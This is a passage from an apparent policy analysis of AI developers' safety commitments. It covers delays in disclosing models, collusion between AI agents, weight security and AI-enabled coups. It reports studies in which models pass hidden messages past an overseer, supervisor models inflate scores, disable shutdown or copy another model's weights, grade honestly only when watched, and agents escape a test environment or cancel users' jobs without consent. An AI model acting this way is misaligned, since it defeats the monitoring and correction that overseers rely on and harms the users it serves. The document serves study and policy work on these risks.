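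A company can reasonably spend some of those six weeks testing a model before outsiders use it, but the delay matters more as research speeds up. If AI progress doubled in speed, as in Anthropic's threshold, the three months between California's summaries would bring as much progress as six months did before. A model might already have helped to train its replacement by the time officials read about it.

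### Would earlier disclosure do more harm than good?

Developers have good reasons not to announce every internal model. An announcement could show rivals what is possible and thieves what is worth stealing. Writing it also takes time, often from the same people who test the model. Limited internal use can also make models safer. OpenAI discovered its long-running model's failures because a limited group used it under monitoring before the company offered it more widely. If disclosure rules made that stage slow and expensive, companies might shorten it, or call it research to avoid the rules.

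Stix and colleagues propose "targeted transparency" to address the worry about leaks. Before internal deployment, a company would write a system card covering the model's abilities, test results and safeguards, and share it only with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. They found similar arrangements in other dangerous fields, including work with biological agents and new pesticides. Kwon and Casper add that American nuclear plants have federal inspectors on site, and that drug companies submit detailed plans to the regulator before starting trials. Stix and colleagues also suggest that governments offer companies access to energy and stronger security in return for information.

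This reply works well against the worry about secrets, since METR has already read confidential versions of Anthropic's reports and California already receives confidential summaries. The extra work should also be modest, because Anthropic and OpenAI both say they review models before internal deployment. Sending an existing assessment to a regulator on day 0 would take far less effort than writing a public report. Some delay may also be worth accepting. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra until it could meet its safety standards, and said demanding stronger evidence slows releases but gives it more confidence in them.

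With confidential disclosure, the public would have to trust officials who may lack the expertise to challenge a developer, or who may want the model for their own purposes. Publishing more would reduce that reliance on officials, but the developers' objection to it is stronger, since even a redacted account of a model's abilities can show rivals which lines of research are working.

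## Does any commitment address collusion between AI agents?

The company frameworks compared earlier have no separate category for collusion between AI agents. The EU's Code of Practice mentions collusion but attaches no specific action to it. OpenAI uses AI models to monitor other models inside the company, and Anthropic plans to have AI systems search its development logs for signs of trouble. These safeguards could fail if the monitor colluded with the model it was watching by hiding its misbehavior. Agents could also collude by exchanging hidden messages, and pricing agents could do so by keeping prices high. Competition law covers some price-fixing, though generally only if companies have agreed to it.

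### Collusion, miscoordination and conflict

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which groups of agents fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. For example, if every AI assistant reserved a table at every restaurant in town so that its user could decide later, most people would find it harder to eat out. In collusion, agents cooperate when people don't want them to.

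Human collusion is usually secret and against a rule, but AI collusion may be neither. It can be hard to say that simple pricing software intends anything, and existing law may not forbid what it does. Two copies of a model may act together without communicating because they had the same training. A rule that requires proof of intent or communication could therefore miss much of this collusion.

### Pricing agents

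Economists have studied collusion between pricing agents most closely, because they can calculate what prices would be under competition. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had AI models run four competing firms for 200 rounds. In each round, every model received up to 20 rounds of past prices and its own sales and profits, then set a new price. Lee prompted the models to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning coordination, and they could not communicate. Lee used the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, set to reason as little as possible, and ran each of 11 combinations 20 times.

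Each unit cost the firms 1.00 to supply. Under ordinary competition, all four would charge about 1.33 and earn about 0.08 a round. If they acted as a monopoly, they would charge about 2.05 and earn 0.20. But each firm would then be tempted to cheat. By cutting its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05, it could earn 0.34 and leave each rival with 0.08. Lee measured collusion as the share of the possible extra profit that the firms captured:

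collusion = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Markets with four Claude models scored 79%, so each firm earned about 0.18 a round, more than double the competitive profit. Gemini markets scored 72% and DeepSeek markets 24%. GPT markets captured none of the extra profit, but consumers did not benefit, because the models raised prices above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

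In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models over 300 rounds. All three proprietary models kept prices above the competitive level, with either two or three sellers. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Fish and colleagues in which models also reached high prices without being told to collude. In those experiments, small changes to the prompt substantially changed how high prices went.

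### How fragile is price collusion?

That sensitivity gives sceptics a good argument, because real companies use different models, data and instructions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that such differences often weaken collusion. The paper used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, some of them "patient", meaning that their prompts told them to value future profits. The table shows how far prices rose above the competitive level.

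| Sellers in the market | Price rise |
| --- | --- |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data about its rival | 7% |
| One patient agent and one simpler learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Two patient agents, one using a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

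Lee's results are less reassuring, because markets with a mixture of models were not, taken together, significantly less collusive than markets with only one. The exception was the market with one model from each company, which was less collusive than the average single-model market. The choice of model may explain part of the disagreement. In Lee's experiment, too, DeepSeek's model colluded much less than Claude or Gemini, although it was a different DeepSeek model.

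It is also unclear whether companies can prevent collusion by forbidding it. In a further test by Keppo and colleagues, GPT-5-mini responded to an instruction to avoid collusion. But Lee cites another 2026 study in which a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion, while outside enforcement did.

Whether agents collude also depends on how sellers set them up. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could keep prices high against copies of themselves when they chose a price every round from a full history that included rivals' prices. Agents that received summaries of their own profits and revised their strategy only periodically moved towards competitive prices. The seller makes these choices, so a developer could not tell from the model alone whether it would collude.

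All these markets were simulated, and the best evidence from a real market concerns older software. Hammond and colleagues report that after German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations. According to Lee, margins rose only when both competitors had adopted the software. This suggests that the programs were responding to each other, because a program that just predicted demand better should have helped a station that adopted it alone.

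### Hidden messages

Companies can read what agents write to each other, but agents might hide messages in innocent-looking text. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which one model tried to pass a secret to another while an equally capable overseer model read everything. GPT-4 succeeded without detection 26% of the time, GPT-3.5 18% and Mixtral 8x7B 16%. The much older GPT-2 showed no ability to do it. Nobody had trained the models for the task, and success was more common when the sender and receiver had information that the overseer lacked.

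These models are very old, and newer ones are probably better at hiding messages, though overseers have improved too. The researchers also asked the models to hide the messages, so the experiment measured only their ability to do so. In practice, agents may not need to hide their messages. The roughly 1,200 agents on the message board behind the Hugging Face attack could cooperate without doing so because OpenAI was not running its usual AI monitors on them.

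### Supervisors that protect other models

Safety commitments depend more directly on whether AI supervisors are honest. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models as supervisors, each evaluating another model or managing the files that contained that model's weights. If the supervisor did its job properly, the other model would be shut down. The researchers never asked the supervisor to prevent this and only let it learn how the two had worked together in the past.

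All eight models tested sometimes protected another model by inflating its scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying its weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a good history with the other model (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). Some models acting as supervisors pretended to grade accurately when they thought people were watching and inflated the scores when they thought nobody was. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task, calling it unethical.

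One objection is that researchers can prompt models into this sort of behaviour without meaning to. In March 2026, Google DeepMind published research on earlier experiments in which models had schemed to avoid their own shutdown. It found that the prompts had often stressed how important it was to achieve a goal, and that the scheming almost disappeared without such language. Dawn Song, who led the work on peer-preservation, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. That is a good answer to the objection, but the models in her team's scenarios still had to choose between doing the job and saving the other model. Most real supervision doesn't involve that choice, so the rates are weak evidence of how often supervisors would cheat in ordinary work.

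An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, supports the basic finding but not all the numbers. It tested five of the models and found the same pattern in most scenarios. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. It also replaced the AI model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four supervising models, the human received about as much protection as the AI had.

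Loyalty between AI systems is therefore a poor explanation. Models may be reluctant to harm whoever they are grading. The motive matters if developers want to train the behaviour away, but the inflated score misleads a company that relies on it whatever the motive.

A monitor may also be lenient without trying to protect anyone. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models judge an action more favourably when it appears to be their own. The bias was largest for incorrect code and harmful actions on a computer, which a monitor most needs to catch. Companies could reduce this bias by using a different model as the monitor, though that model might still deliberately protect the one it watches.

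### Groups that fail without colluding

Agents can also produce dangerous results while trying to do what people want. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient.

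No software could catch 95% of sepsis cases and stay within the cost limit. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even discharging the other 73 at $500 each would bring the average cost to $1,445 per patient. The agents had to miss more cases or spend more money.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software had a detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it. Across the five models tested, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The agents mostly kept to their own parts of the job and none took responsibility for the whole, but they were not conspiring against anyone. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and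 have the manager write a safety specification.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user. In one of its four environments, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their work. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. Many agents in large teams never acted. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent.

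This is closer to conflict than to collusion, and a remedy for one can worsen the other. Cutting off communication makes collusion harder, but it also left these agents much less able to share the budget.

AI agents can sometimes cause harm without colluding, just by being similar. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents in a two-road game were given the same forecast. Their average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by being the only one to switch.

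### Why a model can pass its tests and the group still fail

Developers mostly test one model at a time, and the results may not predict how a group of agents will behave. Srinivasan and colleagues found that Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single-agent results on the sepsis task, but the smallest, 3 points, on the news recommender task. They also cite research in which attackers combined individually safe models to do harmful tasks that neither model could do reliably alone.

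Rare behaviour is also more likely to appear in a large group. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would start breaking a rule and others would follow. Testing a single agent would almost never reveal this. Among 1,000 independent agents, the chance that at least one would start is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

Testing groups of agents is harder because there are so many possible combinations. Even Lee's market, where four firms each choose from four models, has 35 possible combinations, of which Lee tested 11. With ten firms and ten models there would be 92,378. Developers can't test them all, but they could test the combinations that customers use most.

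No developer can check for collusion alone when the agents come from different companies. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini tended to pull prices up, while two firms run by GPT were enough to stop any market from settling. Google could not have learned about these effects by testing Gemini only against itself. Outside the laboratory, each developer may see its own model's reasoning but not its rivals', and a marketplace operator may see every price but none of the reasoning.

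### What the commitments say

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control as the inability to direct, modify or shut down "a model". Its capability tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control also describe what a single model can do. A group of agents might therefore reach a dangerous level that none of them would reach alone. OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, which leaves room to consider teamwork, but this is not a promise to test groups.

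Other companies could assess collusion under their broader headings for misalignment. Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes sabotage, for example, could cover several models working together to sabotage its research. That would only partly pass the first test of coverage, because a reader could not tell from the heading whether the company had considered cooperation between models.

The EU's Code of Practice addresses collusion more explicitly. An appendix lists collusion with other AI systems among the model tendencies that companies should consider when they look for systemic risks. But collusion is not one of the four risks that companies must always assess, and the Code does not tie any particular finding about it to a fixed action.

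California's SB 53 could cover collusion that causes certain kinds of harm. If agents jointly evaded their developer's control and caused more than 50 deaths in a single incident, the harm could fall within the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. Collusion between pricing agents that overcharged millions of people would be much harder to fit into that definition, however large the total cost.

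### Does competition law fill the gap?

Competition law can apply to companies that agree to fix prices and use software to carry out the agreement. It is harder to apply to agents that arrive at high prices independently because, as Lee notes, the law generally requires an agreement, and the agents in these experiments never made one. Keppo and colleagues report that a senior US Justice Department official has warned of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement".

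Authorities may be able to act against the conditions that make collusion easier. The Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents, targeted information sharing between competitors. Keppo and colleagues' experiments support this approach, since prices rose by 7% when one agent had less data about its rival, compared with 22% when both had full data.

Liability would still be difficult to assign. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini did most to raise prices but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which undercut it slightly. Punishing the firm that raised prices would therefore target a different company than punishing the one that profited most. Either rule would apply to the sellers and would not by itself require developers to test how their models behave together.

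Competition law also covers only collusion in markets, such as price fixing. It does not cover an AI supervisor that hides another model's failures, which is the form of collusion that most threatens the companies' own safeguards.

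## Who has promised to stop the theft of model weights?

Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to protect their model weights, but neither promises to stop a determined attack by a leading state. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on computers the developer does not control, where the developer cannot monitor it, block dangerous requests or shut it down. California's law requires a company to report a theft only if the theft leads to death or injury.

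### What a thief gains

Model weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reports that training GPT-4 had cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a model cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so. Someone who steals the weights pays only the running cost. The figures are old, but this difference is why RAND treats weights as the most important thing to protect.

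Thieves could also run a stolen model without its safeguards. Anthropic's protections against help with biological weapons include classifiers, separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. Thieves would not run them. The model itself might still refuse some requests, but thieves could retrain it, or steal one of the "helpful-only" versions that companies use internally. A single theft could therefore undo the protections against biological weapons, the threat that company frameworks cover best.

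A stolen model is more valuable if it can do AI research, because it could help the thief build better models. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect states to have strong incentives to steal such a model or to stop rivals from getting one.

### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government, and defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should stop.

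| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can each run more than 100 a year | 4 |
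| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | 8 |

A system at SL1 to SL4 should be "likely" to stop the attackers its level is meant for. For SL5, RAND requires only a plausible claim that the system would stop most of them. Each level comes with a list of minimum measures. The experts largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The levels are therefore useful for describing a company's goal, but a company that has adopted every measure on a list can't be sure it has reached that level.

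### What the highest level would take

In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5. A non-profit task force that includes Thiergart and colleagues, with advisers from AI companies and government, wants companies to be able to achieve it by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

Its draft standard calls for a network with no outside connections. The network would hold the weights of the most dangerous models in "enclaves", each within a single building and running only approved code. Staff would need intensive vetting to enter sensitive areas unescorted, and a second person would have to be present. A physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave would protect the weights even if everything else failed.

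This last measure works because weights are large. Copying a two-terabyte model over a connection limited to one megabyte a second would take about 23 days, which gives the company time to notice. But the limit would also slow legitimate work. Developers who train one model across several sites need to move large amounts of data between them, and under the draft they would have to carry most of it on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make such training infeasible. RAND's experts had a heated debate about the same kind of limit, which some thought highly effective and others thought useless and disruptive.

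Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale facilities would require "tens of billions" in funding. Nevo proposes that the American government own the facilities and run them with companies.

Protecting a finished model may be much easier. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers could already use proven technology to build SL5 facilities that only run trained models. Operators would have to accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. These restrictions might suit an emergency service or a defence ministry, but they would suit an AI company much less because its researchers constantly change their models and code. The task force is most concerned about a company close to automating AI research, which would find the restrictions hardest to accept.

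### Anthropic's promises

Anthropic's current protections follow its ASL-3 standard, which is different from RAND's SL3. One of ASL-3's two aims is to keep outsiders from illicitly obtaining weights, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company's non-binding list of planned controls, published in October 2024, included giving employees only temporary access to weights, with a colleague's approval, and planting fake weights that would expose an intruder who accessed them.

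In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard. The standard already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now also excluded all insiders compromised by a state and sophisticated insiders in general, although SL3 is meant to stop insiders. Anthropic reasoned that its biological threat model required many people to gain access to an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get it through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any request, than through theft by one of a few capable employees. This reasoning is sensible if the thief keeps the model private, but an employee who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded copy.

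Anthropic's recommendations to the industry for more advanced models include defences against malicious employees with the highest level of access, who are among the people ASL-3 doesn't cover.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as of 19 October, Anthropic (2026) aimed to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It also said that models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, several months before that deadline. On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had already met its threshold for automated research. If it finishes the improvements on time, it will therefore likely have spent almost eight months past the threshold without all of them in place.

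Anthropic also completed two experimental projects in September. In the first, engineers built a small prototype of how the company would work under extreme security, mainly to learn how much it would reduce productivity. They gave little attention to physical security. Anthropic has begun using some of the controls and plans to run models in isolated environments soon, although in May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company had postponed part of this project from May to September so that staff could work on ordinary improvements. That was probably the right priority, since a thief will look for the weakest point.

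The second project checks that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. It could reveal that an attacker had altered or replaced a model, but it would not stop anyone from copying the weights.

### Which attackers has nobody promised to stop?

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists security measures without specifying which attackers they should stop. OpenAI says it encrypts weights, monitors them continuously, logs access and requires more than one person to approve access. It limits how much data authorised staff can extract through the systems that reach the weights, and it screens employees and contractors. Outside firms test its defences and certify its security management. OpenAI therefore has more outside checking on security than on most other subjects, but certification of its security management doesn't establish that it could keep out a foreign intelligence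 agency.

The list is still an improvement. Nevo had criticised OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* because it included no concrete security commitments, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo also objected to version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, since revised. Under that version, the company planned only SL2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, which would not have stopped criminal syndicates or insiders.

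Companies may have better security than they have promised. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts leading developers at roughly SL3 and credits Anthropic with some SL4 measures, such as allowing only approved programs to run. No public audit confirms this estimate.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has unconditionally promised to stop even the standard operations of leading states, which SL4 addresses. Anthropic recommends SL4 to the industry, and OpenAI names no level. Even Anthropic's recommendation does not cover states' top-priority operations. A comment on *The Checklist*, an essay about what successful AI safety would involve, objects to a similar standard because states would treat the most powerful models as top-priority targets. Anthropic adds that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". No security team could truthfully say otherwise,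 but a company can name the attackers it is preparing for without guaranteeing that it will stop them.

### What the law requires

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own description of how it secures unreleased weights. OpenAI says it encrypts these weights, so California could penalise it for failing to do so. California could not use this duty to penalise a company whose published measures were too weak, because the Act sets no minimum level of security.

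SB 53's reporting rule is weaker still. Suppose a company discovers in March that thieves have copied an unreleased model, and nobody has been hurt. The law does not require the company to tell the state. If the thieves use the model in an attack that kills someone in September, the company has to report the theft only then, six months after officials could have started warning hospitals or looking for the stolen copy.

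The EU is stricter about timing. Companies that follow the Code of Practice must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and theft of weights would presumably count as one. As with the Hugging Face break-in, however, the duty might not apply to a model used only internally.

In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) suggests treating any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not it has caused harm. This would fix the main flaw in California's rule. Anthropic also deserves credit for proposing it, since the company would have to report its own failures.

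### Known leaks

RAND counted one certain and one arguable case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing the leaks of a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Both companies release many of their models' weights anyway.

Anthropic's best-known recent security lapses did not involve the theft of weights. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic began the model's restricted release. This was less serious than taking the weights, because Anthropic could still cut the group off. A month earlier, Anthropic had accidentally exposed information about the same model through a badly configured publishing system, and then exposed the source code of its programming tool. *Closing the AI Security Gap* takes these lapses as evidence of poor basic security. They show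 carelessness, but companies usually guard weights more closely than web pages, so the lapses are only indirect evidence of how easily someone could steal a model.

The lack of publicly known thefts in 2025 and 2026 is also weak evidence of safety. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and skilled intruders often go undetected for years. A company that discovered a theft might have no legal duty to announce it.

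### Copying a model without stealing it

A rival can also imitate a model through distillation, which means training another model on a large number of the first model's answers. The rival doesn't need the original weights and may only need an ordinary customer account. Encryption and guarded buildings don't prevent this, so developers have to limit how much each customer can ask and look for suspicious patterns of use.

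In 2024 Anthropic dropped its promise to protect models under ASL-2, its standard for less capable models, against distillation. It argued that those models were not yet dangerously capable, though distillation remained a concern for stronger ones. The draft SL5 standard treats a model's outputs as assets to protect, partly because they can be used for distillation.

A thief could also catch up by stealing research methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that an employee can pass on some of these in a brief conversation. Limits on data transfers would not stop such a leak, though the thief would still need the computing power and data to train a model.

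Some developers publish their weights, and RAND notes that securing particular copies has no value once a model is public. The equivalent safeguard is to withhold the model, as Meta promised in 2025 to do for "High" risk models. SB 53's requirement to describe weight security covers only unreleased weights.

Open release also limits how long it is useful to keep weights secret. If another company publishes an equally capable model a year after a theft, the thief got that capability only a year early. That year could still matter a great deal if defenders would have used it to fix software flaws or prepare for an epidemic.

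### When the thief is the model

A model might also copy its own weights to computers outside the company. Thiergart and colleagues class this as a distinct kind of insider threat. Locks and background checks would be useless against such a model because it would already be running on the company's machines, perhaps with permission to write code and start other programs.

There is some evidence that models would do something like stealing their own weights. In the peer-preservation experiments, models sometimes copied another model's weights to a different server, and in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment. Neither case shows that a model could get its weights out of a well-defended data centre and then find enough computing power to keep running.

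Many defences against human thieves would also help against misaligned models. A limit on outgoing data works the same way whoever is sending it. Under the draft SL5 standard, AI models would run their research experiments outside the enclaves that hold the most sensitive weights. But the draft contains no measures specifically for misaligned models, and the task force expects to address them in later versions. OpenAI says it runs models in restricted environments and limits their outside connections by default, though events in July showed that agents could get around such limits. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has committed to a fixed response if it discovers that a model can replicate itself.

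### Should companies wait for government help?

Companies can reasonably argue that they cannot stop the strongest states alone. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough to find a spy, since governments have information and legal powers that employers lack. Nevo adds that intelligence agencies could test a company's defences with techniques that commercial testers cannot reproduce. Companies also have too little reason to pay for defences against these states, because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people, and a company that spent heavily could fall behind its rivals.

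In August the US standards agency NIST published a draft on securing AI data centres, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's summary. But construction is moving faster than the standards. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that the centres now planned are not on track to withstand attacks by advanced states. It adds that security features cost less if builders include them from the start, and that sometimes they can't be added later.

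Critics can reply that companies don't have to build models they cannot protect. Anthropic accepted this argument in the promise it dropped in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own. Several now support a pause in principle, but only if competitors in other countries, including China, stop at the same time under verifiable terms.

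Anthropic argues against pausing alone because careless developers would then take the lead. That argument is much less convincing if those developers can steal the leader's work. If a state can copy Anthropic's best model, every improvement Anthropic makes also improves the model that the state can steal.

Anthropic still promises to delay in narrower circumstances. If it has a model that crosses its automated-research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its recommendations for the industry. Those recommendations include security at about SL4. It must also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own are worse. Neither condition is easy to meet. OpenAI rated its own model "High" for self-improvement in November, so Anthropic would struggle to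 show a clear lead.

A slowdown would also have to make weights harder to steal. Anthropic's pause on general releases, announced on 30 November, does not do this, because the unreleased models are still on its servers. OpenAI's response to Astra was more relevant, because the company suspended many tasks involving the model until they met a stricter security standard. Companies could similarly keep their most capable models out of wide internal use until they reached SL4. RAND expects SL5 to need help from national security agencies, but it does not say this about SL4, so waiting for government is a poor excuse for missing SL4.

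An international agreement could reduce the security that companies need. Anthropic's recommendations would not require developers to defend their weights against anyone bound by a credible safety regime. But such a regime would have to include the states with the best hackers, and each would need a way to know that the others were not secretly stealing models.

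## Would any commitment stop people from seizing power with AI?

None of the eight company documents compared earlier has a separate category for people who use AI to seize power. Anthropic comes closest to covering the threat. It advises AI companies to adopt controls that bind even their chief executives, and it trains its Claude models to refuse to help anyone take power illegitimately. But it has not promised to adopt those controls itself, and it can change what it trains Claude to refuse.

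### How a small group could take over a state

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes a threat model in which a head of government, a general or the leader of an AI company uses AI to gain control of a state illegitimately. The AI systems may do exactly what their users want, unlike in a loss of control. Such a coup would be easier if AI could replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs, if models were secretly loyal to one person, or if a few people had exclusive access to the most capable systems.

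Would-be rulers have always depended on other people. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. Large plots are also hard to keep secret. If each participant independently has a 5% chance of exposing the plot, the chance that at least one of 50 participants does so is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. With five participants and a large AI workforce, it is about 23%.

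Plotters could seize power by replacing people with AI only if AI systems could do most of the jobs that matter, including the use of force, and would obey the plotters even when the law forbids it. AI is much closer to replacing office staff than soldiers. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI at least several times a week. Those employees still hold their jobs and can still refuse an order. Their refusal will matter until the government can do without them, and an army could not do without soldiers until it had large numbers of robots or autonomous weapons.

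A model with a secret loyalty covertly advances somebody's interests. In the most dangerous version, the model would look for chances to advance those interests without being prompted, hide its loyalty from testers, and work in places where it could affect who holds power. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models lack the intelligence, independence and awareness of their situation to do this, but may acquire them soon. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that, in small open models, black-box tests mostly missed a planted loyalty, while checks of the training data caught it. That is a problem for outside evaluators, who usually see far less of the training data than the company does.

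Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely to tamper with a model and company insiders moderately likely. They single out executives, who may get past ordinary controls because they can often override security measures, present unusual access as a business need, and influence internal reviews. Junior engineers have less authority but more direct access to training, so a company has to guard against both.

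Sole access to a powerful model would matter most if the model were much better than anyone else's and the group controlling it had time to exploit that lead. Otherwise, rivals and governments could use their own AI to detect and resist an attempt to seize power. A company might build such a lead by keeping its best models for internal use, though Anthropic and OpenAI currently seem too close in capability for either to have one.

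A government could also get sole access by restricting everyone else's. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. These restrictions show how quickly a government can cut off the public's access, though there is no sign that officials wanted the models for themselves.

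### Controls that bind the chief executive

Anthropic's policy mentions power in its threshold for automated research. The threshold concerns AI that greatly speeds up research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself, where fast progress could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". This phrase seems to be about rivalry between countries, and a president who used AI to end elections at home might not change the balance between them. For now, Anthropic tests only for automated AI research, partly because other fields are harder to assess.

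At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would not become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe. Developers would probably need rules for internal use, and controls or monitoring to stop anyone, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around them. They would also have to consider internal tools with fewer restrictions and unauthorized changes to models. These measures would address secret loyalties and the misuse of internal models, although the policy never mentions a coup.

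Anthropic declared in November that it had met the threshold, so by its own reasoning the industry should have these controls now, but its own plan requires less. AI systems will search its development logs for worrying behaviour by insiders and for training data that conflicts with the values it has published for Claude. This could defend well against a secret loyalty, given how well checks of training data worked in Lamerton and Roger's experiment. However, the policy does not specify who would receive an alert about the chief executive, or what that person would have to do.

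The chief executive also has considerable power under the policy, including a say in whether each risk assessment is adequate. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one board member must receive any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The policy has no such rule for reports about the chief executive, though the board gets quarterly updates on all reports and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk. Anthropic must also share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, which makes it harder for a few leaders to hide a dangerous model if the model appears in those reports.

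The Future of Life Institute found related weaknesses elsewhere. It urges OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. It could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. It found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but thought the company had undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a critic. OpenAI's rule that more than one person must approve access to model weights would hinder a lone employee, but perhaps not a chief executive who could choose the approvers.

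### Can a model refuse its own maker?

Anthropic also relies on Claude itself to refuse. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, quotes a passage from it that compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should likewise refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. This responds directly to the first part of the threat model, since an AI that does the work of soldiers and officials should also act as a check on their leaders.

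Training does not reliably achieve this. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the document describes, and many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew it was out of bounds. Unlike a soldier ordered to shoot at a crowd, a model asked to draft dismissal letters or schedule troop transport may not realize it is helping with a coup, because the task can look routine. Copies of the same model also tend to decide alike, so 1,000 copies do not provide 1,000 separate chances that one will object.

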